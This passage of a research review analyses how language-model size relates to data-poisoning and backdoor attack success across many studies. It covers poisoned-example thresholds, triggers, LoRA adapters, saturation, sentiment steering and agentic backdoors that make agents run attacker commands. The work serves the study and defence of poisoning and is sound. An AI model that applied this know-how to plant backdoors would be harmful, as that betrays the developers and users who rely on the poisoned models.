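The false trigger rates support this reading. With 160 poisoned examples, the highest rate rose from 16.7% for the 7-billion model to 24.4% for the 13-billion model and 39.4% for the 30-billion model. The 30-billion model responded more often than the 7-billion model to the full trigger, but also to incomplete ones. Subtracting the highest false trigger rate from ASR leaves 11.4 points for both of these models and 45.6 for the 13-billion model, which shows no steady trend with size. The comparison is rough because the false trigger rates leave out messages whose correct label is already "joy". Li and colleagues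 also found that larger models were more prone to overgeneralise a backdoor, though after full fine-tuning on data that was half poisoned.

With 800 poisoned examples, the 30-billion-parameter model made the opposite mistake: it almost never responded to an incomplete trigger, but it missed about half of the complete ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that models in this range sometimes overlearn the counter-examples, so that the keys begin to suppress the backdoor. If so, the dip reflects a poor balance between learning to respond to complete triggers and learning to ignore incomplete ones, and is weak evidence about how readily a large model learns from poisoned data.

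Training the same three LLaMA models without counter-examples would test this directly. If the larger models still needed more poison, the case that larger models are harder to backdoor would be much stronger. The team trained only LLaMA-7B this way, and ran its single-key attacks only on models with 6 to 7 billion parameters.

### Poison that ruins the output

Wan and colleagues found a negative trend with model size in a second experiment on Tk-Instruct, which avoids some of these problems. The attack was meant to make the model fail at any task, such as translating or summarising, whenever the input contained the trigger. They fine-tuned models of the same sizes on 756 tasks, some of which contained poisoned examples with the trigger phrase in place of the correct answer. They then measured how much inserting the trigger lowered scores on 119 other tasks.

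Scores fell by an average of 36.9 points for the 770-million-parameter model and 25.0 for the 11-billion-parameter model. According to Bowen and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model did about as badly as the smallest. Saturation is unlikely to explain why larger models didn't lose more, because the largest model had the most room left to get worse. Larger models also tend to start with higher scores, so the smallest probably had fewer points to lose, yet it lost more than the largest.

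It is less clear whether the 12-point gap between model sizes would persist if the models were retrained. The fall in scores ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs when the researchers poisoned 18 tasks, but only from 42.9 to 46.0 when they spread the poison over 36. A 12-point gap would be unremarkable with 18 poisoned tasks but large with 36.

A lower score also doesn't mean that a model learned what the attacker taught. The poisoned examples trained the models to repeat the trigger phrase, but the outputs were often empty or a single character, and averaged two characters. The attack may have worked partly by disrupting the models, and a larger model might withstand disruption better while still learning a precise rule more quickly. That would reconcile this result with the first Tk-Instruct experiment, in which larger models were more likely to call a hostile text positive.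 Neither experiment tested an adapter.

### The Gemma 2 exception

Bowen and colleagues found that susceptibility rose with model size on average, but larger Gemma 2 models seemed to learn less from poisoned data than smaller ones. To examine this, they replaced their regression's single $\beta$ with a separate slope for each model series, so a negative slope for Gemma 2 means that susceptibility falls with size in that family. They had not predicted that Gemma 2 would stand out and picked it because its slope looked unusual, which makes the raw estimate of that slope misleading.

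If all eight series had the same true slope, random error would still make some estimates higher than others. If the errors were independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the lowest of the eight estimates would on average be about 1.4 standard errors below the true slope. Anyone who singled out that series and treated its estimate as accurate would report an exception that did not exist.

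#### How shrinkage corrects the estimate

The team's main correction, called shrinkage, pulls each estimate towards the average of the group. It assumes that the true slopes follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, both of which it estimates from the data. If the errors are independent and a series has a raw slope $\hat\beta_s$ with standard error $e_s$, the corrected slope is

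$$w\hat\beta_s + (1-w)\mu_0, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + e_s^2}$$

A precise estimate gets a weight $w$ close to 1 and hardly moves, while a noisy one moves most of the way to the group mean. For example, suppose a raw slope is −0.15 in a group with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If the standard error is 0.05, the weight is 0.8 and the corrected slope is −0.11, with a 99% probability that the true slope is negative. If the standard error is 0.10, the weight is 0.5, the corrected slope is −0.05 and the probability drops to 76%.

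The table shows the results for Gemma 2 after five epochs, next to the average slope for all series. The last column comes from a separate method, used as a check, that adjusts directly for having picked the lowest estimate.

| Dataset | Average slope, all series | Gemma 2 slope after shrinkage | Probability that it is negative | 95% interval from the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | −0.063 | 0.962 | −0.207 to −0.035 |
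| Sentiment steering | 0.040 | −0.141 | over 0.999 | −0.224 to −0.058 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | −0.011 | 0.637 | −0.106 to 0.050 |

The negative trend is clearest for sentiment steering, where the interval lies below zero after every epoch. For harmful answers, the intervals after the first two epochs include zero. For the code backdoor, the only one of the three attacks with a true trigger, all five intervals include zero, and a probability of 0.637 is not much better than chance. Gemma 2 is therefore good evidence that larger models in a family can better resist some kinds of poisoning, but not that larger Gemma 2 models better resist backdoors.

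Even the strong results need some caution, because each series has only three models on average, so each slope depends on very little data. Shrinkage also treats its estimates of the group's mean and spread as exact, although they come from only eight slopes. This can make probabilities such as 0.999 look more certain than they are.

#### Distillation or a weak small model

Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation might have caused the trend. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Distillation could produce this trend only if it affected the sizes differently, for instance because the developer distilled only the smaller models. Researchers could test this by training otherwise similar models with and without distillation and then poisoning them in the same way.

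The trend might also come from the smallest model being unusually vulnerable. The team found that Gemma 2 2B learned more from poisoned data than other models of about its size. In a family of three, one vulnerable small model is enough to produce a downward trend. If three models evenly spaced in log size had susceptibility scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, from smallest to largest, the fitted slope would be negative even though the two larger models were equally susceptible. In that case, the Gemma 2 results would show that one small model is vulnerable, but not how to make large models safer. Comparing the larger Gemma 2 models with similarly sized models from other families would help settle this.

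### A weak attack on a 70-billion model

The more recent *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower ASR in its largest model than in its smallest, but no steady decline in between. It planted backdoors in six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test detection methods. One attack used a trigger to make answers on any subject intensely negative. The strongest version had an ASR of 83% in the 1-billion model, 5% in a 7-billion model, 75% in a 12-billion model and 8% in the 70-billion model.

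Hughes and colleagues call this attack sentiment steering, but another attack in their benchmark is closer to what Yan and colleagues did. That attack makes answers negative only when they concern one named person, and it had an ASR of 100% in the 70-billion-parameter model, the highest of the six. They trained that model only with LoRA, because full fine-tuning needed too much memory, but used both methods elsewhere in the benchmark. The low ASR for sentiment steering could therefore be due to the training method or the model family as easily as to size.

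## The view that size alone decides little

Several recent studies found no clear link between a model's size and a backdoor's attack success rate. The number of poisoned examples, the behaviour the attacker wants and the training settings mattered more in their results. However, only one of the fine-tuning experiments behind this view definitely trained an adapter, and some of the best-known ones did not compare model sizes.

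### The same 250 documents at four sizes

The most influential evidence comes from pretraining. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

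In these runs, they measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rather than ASR. They compared the perplexity of what each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly broken down by that point. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

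The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If attackers had to poison a fixed share of the text, they would have needed about 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest.

### What "near-constant" means

The claim concerns models whose clean training text grows with their size, so it does not compare sizes on identical data. Size and clean text may both make little difference. It could also be that larger models learn more from each poisoned document, but the extra clean text dilutes the poison enough to cancel that effect.

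A simple formula shows why the main result cannot separate these explanations. Suppose the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is

$$p = c\,\frac{D^{b}}{N^{a}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of clean text and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ reflects how much size helps the attacker, and $b$ how much clean text gets in the way. If $D$ is always $20N$, then $p$ is proportional to $N^{b-a}$. A constant $p$ shows that $a$ and $b$ are about equal, but they could both be zero or both be large.

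Souly and colleagues consider the second explanation when discussing Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models were more susceptible on average. They argue that the two results are compatible as long as extra clean data weakens the poison at least slightly.

Varying the clean text from half to twice the usual amount made little difference to the final result at a given size, which suggests that $b$ is small and therefore that $a$ is small too. Two models of different sizes also read similar amounts of text. The 600-million-parameter model with twice the usual text read about 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half the usual text read about 20 billion. Both learned the backdoor from 250 documents, although one was more than three times as large. The researchers did not vary the amount of text for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

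"Near-constant" also allows some variation. At every size, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, so one model might need 120 and another 240. A large difference is less likely, because the models began to produce gibberish after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents during training. These numbers were closest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

### Poison count and dataset size in fine-tuning

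Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and repeated each setting five times. They don't state whether they trained all the model's weights or an adapter, but they mention LoRA as one possible reason a closed model gave different results, which suggests they didn't use it for Llama.

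The poison count mattered far more than the poisoning rate. The researchers summarised the Llama results with a fitted formula, in which $n$ is the size of the training set and $p$ is the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{p}}$$

As $p$ grows, the exponent approaches zero and ASR approaches 86%. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives an ASR of 61% for a training set of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. The poisoning rate is a hundred times lower in the larger set, but three or four more poisoned examples would raise its ASR to 61%.

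The formula is only a rough guide. The researchers warn that small changes to the data or the fitting method could produce a different equation. One model they examined more closely, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests, which is above the formula's maximum.

Their other fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish the details of its method, but the researchers think it very likely trains a small set of parameters, as LoRA does. One backdoor made the model answer in German. Its ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

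The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, had a much larger effect. With 1,000 training examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR of 80% from 20 to 90.

GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did to learn the backdoor that unlocked harmful answers. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the fine-tuning method, the learning rate or model size. The experiments cover one open model and one closed model, so they do not compare known model sizes. They show that adding clean data offers little protection to a given model, but not whether a larger model would need more or fewer poisoned examples.

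### One-word agreement at 1 and 8 billion parameters

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, compared fine-tuning on two model sizes, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, using training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and 5 to 250 poisoned ones. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a trigger with the one-word answer "Sure", so the training data contained no harmful answers. They measured how often the model began with "Sure" and how often it went on to give a harmful answer, and they called the second rate the attack success rate (ASR).

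At both sizes, the models began almost every triggered answer with "Sure" once the training set contained about 50 poisoned examples. The attack success rate (ASR) levelled off around the same point, at about 80% for the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with less than 15% without the trigger. Tan and colleagues concluded that the threshold was largely independent of model size. They used the same learning rate for both models and trained each for one epoch. However, they describe the method only as supervised fine-tuning, which could mean full fine-tuning or an adapter.

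The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of model size. Each ASR figure is the median of three runs, each tested on 100 requests. A single run has a standard error of four or five percentage points from the choice of requests alone. Results also varied widely between runs with fewer than 50 poisoned examples, where a difference in how fast the models learn would be easiest to see. The two models come from different Llama releases, so they may differ in more than size.

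Changing the training data moved the threshold more than the eightfold difference in size did. When the researchers removed all harmful requests and attached the trigger to harmless ones, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples before they reliably answered "Sure". The attack success rate for the 1-billion-parameter model then reached only about 20%.

GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, also learned the trigger after about 50 poisoned examples, roughly as many as the Llama models needed. But it stopped after "Sure", so its ASR was close to zero. Tan and colleagues suggest that stronger safety training made the difference. If so, models can differ widely in ASR even when they learn a backdoor about equally easily.

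### Older attacks on three small models

Li and colleagues repeated several published attacks on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, where the last part of each name gives the size in billions of parameters. All three were base models, without the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. The attacks had different goals:

- Virtual prompt injection is the method that Yan and colleagues used for sentiment steering. It can also add a line of code to answers about a programming language. Its poisoning rate was 1%.
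- AutoPoison makes a model mention a brand or refuse ordinary requests. It has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. Its poisoning rate was 10%.
- BackdoorUnalign makes a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The training set had 440 examples, 20 of them poisoned.
- BadAgent makes a model that operates a computer run a malicious command. The researchers tried it with 156 and with 31 poisoned examples, each time alongside 156 clean ones.

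The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the behaviour appeared.

| Attack | Training method | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection, sentiment | Full | 69.5 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Virtual prompt injection, code | Full | 69.0 | 71.5 | 64.5 |
| AutoPoison, brand name | Full | 4.0 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| AutoPoison, refusal | Full | 27.0 | 26.6 | 24.4 |
| BackdoorUnalign | QLoRA, rank 64 | 84 | 96 | 64 |
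| BadAgent, 156 poisoned examples | Full | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BadAgent, 31 poisoned examples | Full | 90 | 20 | 0 |

Li and colleagues found no clear trend with size in virtual prompt injection or AutoPoison. The two Llama models make the cleaner comparison because they belong to the same family. From 1 to 3 billion parameters, the figure rises in four rows, falls in two and stays the same in one. Most of the changes are small. Each figure for virtual prompt injection is based on 200 questions and has a standard error of about three points, so a rise of 2 or 2.5 points could be due to chance.

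Success rates differ far more between the attacks than between the models. Virtual prompt injection succeeded in 64.5% to 71.5% of cases, while AutoPoison inserted the brand name in 4% to 7.4%, despite a poisoning rate ten times as high. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to the trigger, arguing that it is easier to teach a model a behaviour for one topic than for every answer. The two attacks also aim to produce different behaviours, so the trigger may not be the only reason.

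The sentiment attack was supposed to make answers about Joe Biden negative, but it made them positive. None of the three models gave any negative answers, so ASR was 0% under the usual definition. All three shifted toward positive answers by a similar amount. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 caused this, since it both wrote the poisoned examples and rated the answers. The code attack gives firmer evidence because a text search can establish whether the line of code appears.

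#### The one adapter experiment

BackdoorUnalign is the only attack in the table that used an adapter. Its ASR was 84% on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 96% on the 3-billion-parameter model. Without the trigger, the smaller model already complied with 78% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the larger one. The trigger therefore added 6 points in the smaller model and 86 in the larger. Much of this gap arises because the smaller model rarely refused even without the trigger, so the backdoor could add little. Li and colleagues exclude the smaller model from their comparison of attack effectiveness for this reason.

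That leaves the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had a lower ASR of 64%. The researchers also attacked assistant-trained versions of both models, and Llama's ASR was again higher, at 82% compared with 56% for Qwen. Model family is a more likely explanation for these gaps than Qwen's extra one billion parameters, although the tests used only 50 harmful requests.

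#### Where size may still matter

BadAgent shows how much a result can depend on the amount of poison. With 156 poisoned examples, all three models ran the malicious command every time the trigger appeared. With 31, ASR was 90% for the smallest model and 0% for the largest. But training history alone changed ASR by 50 points at the same size: the assistant version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an ASR of 70%, compared with 20% for the base version. The gap between the smallest and largest models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that larger models are harder to attack.

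Another attack Li and colleagues reproduced suggests that size can matter when a backdoor relies on an ability that small models lack. The attacker poisons examples in one language, hoping the backdoor will also work in others. In the original research, the attack became much more effective as the multilingual model BLOOM grew from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and ASR generally exceeded 90% at the larger size. On the three small models, ASR was 0% in all 24 tests across languages. Li and colleagues suggest that these models do not connect languages well enough for the backdoor to carry over.

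### A harder backdoor that favours larger models

The strongest reply to this view is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, each at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Clean data and poison therefore stayed constant while size changed, unlike in the main comparison by Souly and colleagues. The researchers then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command.

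They compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system works, while others showed sample conversations in which an assistant followed it. The trigger was either a rare string that an attacker would have to insert or ordinary text that could appear naturally in a user's request. The table gives the ASR after all training, as a percentage averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

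| Poison and trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule, ordinary text | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) |
| Stated rule, rare string | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) |
| Conversations, ordinary text | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) | 0.3 (0.0–0.9) | 3.2 (1.4–5.9) |
| Conversations, rare string | 0.0 (0.0–0.1) | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) | 0.0 (0.0–0.1) |

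A prompt counts as a success in these figures if the agent produces the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so they are not comparable with ASR in most other studies. An agent that produced the command in 2% of attempts on every prompt would score about 48%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues report that ASR rose with size in every configuration and showed no sign of levelling off. The first row is good evidence of a rise, because even the worst run of the 4-billion-parameter model beat the best run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. With a stated rule and a rare string, the averages rise but the ranges overlap, and with conversations and a rare string, the attack failed at every size. An average of 92.7% leaves little room for growth, so only the weaker attacks could show whether the trend continues in larger models.

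Model size may affect how well a model keeps a backdoor more than how well it learns one. Immediately after pretraining, ASR for the attack in the first row was 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% from the smallest model to the largest, with no steady rise. After the first stage of clean fine-tuning, it was 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%. The models had not yet learned the format of a conversation when first measured, so a backdoor could have been present without showing. Hu, Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

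Their result is compatible with the near-constant poison count. If larger models are easier to backdoor and more clean text makes the attack harder, ASR should rise when only model size grows, but the number of poisoned examples needed could stay the same when model size and the amount of clean text grow together.

Another possible explanation is the difficulty of the backdoor. The agent had to produce an exact command, rather than gibberish, in situations it had not seen before. The poisoning rate of 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model's ASR was only 1.4%. An easy backdoor may need about the same amount of poison at every model size, while a hard one may reveal differences between models. Because the two pretraining studies differ in both clean data and difficulty, comparing them can't establish which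 explanation is right.

### What pretraining can show about adapters

Pretraining experiments can show whether larger models can learn and keep a rare association when every weight is trained, but a fixed-rank adapter usually trains a smaller share of a larger model. The 4-billion-parameter model that Hu, Hu and colleagues trained is nearly seven times the size of their 0.6-billion-parameter model. It has 36 layers instead of 28, and they are 2.5 times as wide. A fixed-rank adapter on one square matrix as wide as the layer, in every layer, would be only about 3.2 times as large in the bigger model. Any advantage from having more trainable weights could therefore be smaller with LoRA.

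Pretraining also starts from an untrained model, which learns the backdoor while it is still learning language, and in these experiments the model read the text only once. An adapter modifies a model that already knows how to write and may already refuse harmful requests, and developers often train the adapter on the same examples several times. Pretraining results are therefore weak evidence of how many poisoned examples an adapter needs.

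The backdoor in the agents also had to survive several more stages of training on clean data. A backdoor in a finished adapter that an attacker publishes doesn't have to survive this if people use the adapter as it is. If larger models had a higher ASR mainly because they retained the backdoor better, that advantage might disappear with a published adapter. If they learned the backdoor better in the first place, some of the advantage could remain, as long as the adapter had enough capacity to express it.

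## How saturation hides or creates a size effect

As an attacker adds poisoned examples, the attack success rate (ASR) usually follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero at first, climbs steeply through a transition zone, and then levels off, at which point the attack is saturated. If a larger model's curve has the same shape as a smaller model's but starts to climb at a lower poison count, their ASRs will differ greatly in the transition zone and hardly at all on either side of it. Some of the disagreement about model size may therefore come from comparing models at different points on the curve.

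### Two curves from the same poison

Lelle measured most of the curve for two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The backdoor made a classifier of user prompts label malicious prompts benign when they were preceded by the trigger, a short technical citation. Lelle trained both models on the same 546 clean examples plus 0 to 50 poisoned ones, using rank-16 adapters on the same seven matrices in every layer. Every training run lasted 200 steps of 16 examples, so each poisoned example appeared five or six times.

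The table gives the ASR, in percent, on 60 malicious test prompts with the trigger added. The number of training runs for each figure is in brackets.

| Poisoned examples | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 (1) | 0.0 (4) | −1.7 |
| 3 | 0.0 (1) | 6.1 (3) | 6.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 (1) | 25.6 (3) | 25.6 |
| 7 | not tested | 66.1 (3) | – |
| 10 | 1.7 (1) | 85.0 (3) | 83.3 |
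| 15 | 31.1 (3) | 96.1 (3) | 65.0 |
| 20 | 72.8 (3) | 100.0 (1) | 27.2 |
| 25 | 100.0 (1) | 100.0 (1) | 0.0 |
| 50 | 100.0 (1) | 100.0 (1) | 0.0 |

A researcher who used only 3 poisoned examples would conclude that the attack barely works on either model. With 10, they would find the larger model far more vulnerable, and with 25, they would find no difference. The result at 10 examples correctly shows that the larger model needs less poison, but it can make the difference between the models seem larger than it is. The larger model's ASR of 85.0% is fifty times the smaller model's 1.7%, yet the smaller model catches up with only 15 more poisoned examples.

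Even the tie at 25 examples is approximate, because a model that mislabels all 60 test prompts could still have a true ASR as low as about 95%. With 35 poisoned examples, the 7-billion-parameter model got one prompt right and scored 98.3%, below the smaller model's 100% at 25 and 50. Differences this small near 100% are no evidence about the effect of size.

Clean accuracy stayed at about 95% or higher for both models, so again it could not be used to tell where a model was on its curve.

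Lelle also highlights an ASR of 58% for the 7-billion-parameter model with 5 poisoned examples. That figure comes from the most successful of three runs. The other two reached 3.3% and 15.0%, so the average in the table is only 25.6%.

### How a small shift can look large

For the smaller model, Lelle ran a finer sweep, with three training runs at every poison count from 15 to 24:

| Poisoned examples | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
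|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR (%) | 31.1 | 30.6 | 39.4 | 45.6 | 56.1 | 72.8 | 78.9 | 68.9 | 91.7 | 93.9 |

Going from 18 to 20 poisoned examples raised ASR by 27 points. Two models whose curves were identical except for a shift of two examples could therefore appear 27 points apart if tested in this range. That gap would look important, although an attacker could close it with two more examples.

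The curve is also uneven. ASR fell by 10 points between 21 and 22 poisoned examples, then rose by 23 points at the next step. Adding a poisoned example is unlikely to have weakened the backdoor. Lelle thinks some malicious prompts teach the backdoor better than others, so the outcome depends on which ones are randomly selected. However, each run's random seed also determined the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data, so it is impossible to tell from these runs which of the three caused the variation.

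The curves for two model sizes can also cross. In the two-key attack by Huang and colleagues, the attack succeeded more often on both larger LLaMA models than on the smallest with 160 poisoned examples, but most often on the smallest with 480, so one experiment could support opposite conclusions about size. Curves could also cross if a larger model learned a backdoor sooner but had a lower maximum success rate, for instance because it sometimes refused to carry out the behaviour. Whether the larger model looked more or less vulnerable would then depend on the amount of poison.

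### Comparing thresholds

A better measure is the poison count at which each model's ASR passes a fixed level, such as 50%. Toxicologists compare poisons in a similar way, by the dose that kills half of the test animals. If the tested counts fall on either side of the threshold, a straight line between them gives an estimate:

$$p_{50}=p_1+\frac{50-a_1}{a_2-a_1}\,(p_2-p_1)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the poison counts just below and just above the threshold, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the percentage ASRs at those counts. The smaller Qwen model passed 50% between 18 and 19 poisoned examples, and the larger one between 5 and 7:

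$$\text{1.5 billion: } 18+\frac{50-45.6}{56.1-45.6}\times 1\approx 18.4$$

$$\text{7 billion: } 5+\frac{50-25.6}{66.1-25.6}\times 2\approx 6.2$$

The larger model needed about a third as many poisoned examples. Its threshold was about 1.1% of the whole training set, compared with about 3.3% for the smaller model.

Unlike ASR at a single count, this measure doesn't depend on the poison count a researcher chose, and two models can't tie just because both have reached the ceiling. It is also in practical units, the number of examples an attacker has to get into the training data. The estimate is fairly stable because the curves are steep around 50%. An error of 10 points in ASR would move the smaller model's threshold by about one example and the larger model's by about half an example.

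The difference between the two models holds without the straight-line estimate. All three runs of the larger model were above 50% with 7 poisoned examples. The averages and spreads that Lelle reports imply that no run of the smaller model reached 50% with 16 or fewer. In these runs, the larger model needed fewer than half as many poisoned examples to reach 50%.

The choice of threshold still affects the size of the result. Lelle calls a backdoor reliable when its mean ASR is above 90% and varies little between runs. The smaller model first met this standard at 23 poisoned examples and the larger one at 15, which is about two-thirds as many rather than a third. Part of the change comes from testing the larger model at coarser intervals, with no tests between 10 and 15 examples. Linear interpolation between those counts puts the larger model's 90% threshold at about 12, roughly half the smaller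 model's.

The larger model therefore seems to have a bigger advantage when it starts to learn the backdoor than later on. In absolute terms, it needed about 12 fewer poisoned examples to reach 50% and between 8 and 11 fewer to reach 90%. Three runs per count are too few to show whether the curves have different shapes. Reporting both thresholds would at least keep readers from assuming that "a third as much poison" applies to the whole curve.

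### How far Lelle's result extends

This single-author preprint compares two model sizes from one family on one classification task. It gives good evidence that the curve moved between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but two sizes can't show whether the threshold keeps falling in larger models or levels off. The comparison also changed the adapter size along with the base model, because the larger model's adapter had more parameters at the same rank.

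The measurements are fairly coarse. When the ASR is near 50%, using a sample of 60 test prompts gives a single run a standard error of about 6 points. Averaging three runs doesn't remove that error, because they all use the same prompts. Lelle also counted any answer that was neither "malicious" nor "benign" as a successful attack. This probably had little effect, because models trained without poison had an ASR close to zero under the same rule.

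Several points at the top and bottom of the curves each come from a single run. For the smaller model with 25 poisoned examples, the paper elsewhere describes the 100% result as an average over three seeds, but the relevant table refers back to the single run. This matters because runs can differ widely even when their average is high.

In a check on Llama 3.2 1B, a model from another family, 25 poisoned examples gave a mean ASR of 70.6% over three runs. One run reached about 27% to 30%, while the other two reached between 72% and 97%. These are ranges because a second evaluation gave slightly different results. The model wasn't yet saturated at 25 examples, which fits the idea that smaller models need more poison. But this is weak support, because Llama differs from Qwen in other ways and Lelle tested it at only one non-zero poison count.

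Changing the trigger can also shift the curve. When Lelle replaced the technical citation with a longer phrase made mostly of common words, 25 poisoned examples gave the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a mean ASR of 79.4%, whereas the original trigger had reached 100% at the same count. Lelle suggests that a rare word gives the model an easier feature to learn, or that a longer phrase spreads the training signal across more words. The threshold of 23 poisoned examples is therefore specific to one combination of model, trigger, task and training settings, and is not a constant for models of this size.

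ASR with the exact trigger can also stop rising while the backdoor is still changing. Between 25 and 50 poisoned examples, the smaller model's ASR stayed at 100% with the exact trigger but rose from 81% to 90% with looser citations to documents in the same series. Testing variants of the trigger could therefore reveal a difference between two models that both score 100% on the exact trigger.

### Saturation below 100% in sentiment steering

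A sentiment steering attack can saturate at a much lower figure, because even a model that fully adopts the slant won't answer every question negatively. Yan and colleagues generated their poisoned answers by explicitly instructing a teacher model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to make its answers subtly more negative where appropriate. They also gave the teacher the test questions with and without that instruction. The poisoned model learns by imitating the teacher's slanted answers, so the teacher's rate of negative answers with the instruction is a practical ceiling for the attack.

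The table compares the teacher with the fully fine-tuned Alpaca model with 7 billion parameters. All figures are percentages of negative answers.

| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher without the instruction | 0.5 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Teacher with the instruction | 44.0 | 76.5 | 34.0 |
| Alpaca 7B, clean | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Alpaca 7B, poisoned | 44.5 | 72.0 | 32.0 |

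The 44.5% and 32.0% results are almost complete successes when compared with the teacher's figures, so they leave little room for a larger model to do worse. Poisoning raised Alpaca's negative answers by 44.5, 66 and 22 points on the three topics, while the instruction raised the teacher's by 43.5, 72 and 22.5. The increase in the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca was therefore at least nine-tenths of the teacher's on every topic. Alpaca's slightly higher figure on Biden is well within the margin of error for 200 questions.

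Saturation explains why a comparison with the 13-billion-parameter model showed little difference. Yan and colleagues suggest that the attack had probably saturated at their 1% poisoning rate. With LoRA at the same rate, the smallest model remained well below the teacher's figures, which left room for an increase with size. The two results are therefore compatible.

The poisoning curve for Biden supports this explanation. With full fine-tuning, 26 poisoned examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of negative answers from 0% to 26%, and 52 raised it to 40%. The share reached 44.5% with about 260 examples and stayed there with 520. Most of the increase therefore came with the first 52 examples, a tenth of the number used in the comparison with the larger model. A test with 20 or 30 examples would have been much more likely to reveal an effect of model size.

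A threshold of 50% doesn't work for this attack because the ceilings for Biden and abortion are both below it. Researchers could instead find the poison count that produces half of the achievable rise. For Biden, the halfway point is 22% negative answers, which the 7-billion-parameter model passed with fewer than 26 poisoned examples. This threshold depends on the teacher as well as the student, since a blunter instruction or a teacher that criticises more readily would raise both the ceiling and the halfway point.

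A high starting level can hide a size effect, just as a low ceiling can. When Yan and colleagues steered answers about Biden to be positive, the clean model already gave positive answers 82.5% of the time, and the instructed teacher reached 98.0%. Poisoning could therefore add only about 15 points, and any difference between two model sizes could be no larger than that. Abortion left more room, with 35.5% positive answers from the clean model and 83.5% from the instructed teacher.

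### Comparisons with room to rise

Avoiding saturation makes an effect of size easier to see, but the effect need not favour the attacker. Yan and colleagues also trained models to insert an irrelevant line of code into their answers to programming questions. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the 7-billion-parameter model inserted the line 39.6% of the time, compared with 95.7% for the teacher model, which was openly instructed to insert it. The attack worked less well on the 13-billion-parameter model. Saturation can't explain why it didn't work better, because the smaller model's rate left plenty of room for an increase. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at ignoring training examples that look like noise. However, the two models' training settings also differed, so the experiment doesn't establish that size was the cause.

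*PoisonForge* tested 12 models below saturation, fine-tuning each on 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. Lelle's two models also differed most at 10 poisoned examples. The poison was meant to make a model mention a particular year, animal, place or name when it wrote poems, so the task acted as the trigger. Mean ASR ranged from 25.9% to 52.2%, so saturation is unlikely to explain why ASR was only weakly related to model size across the benchmark.

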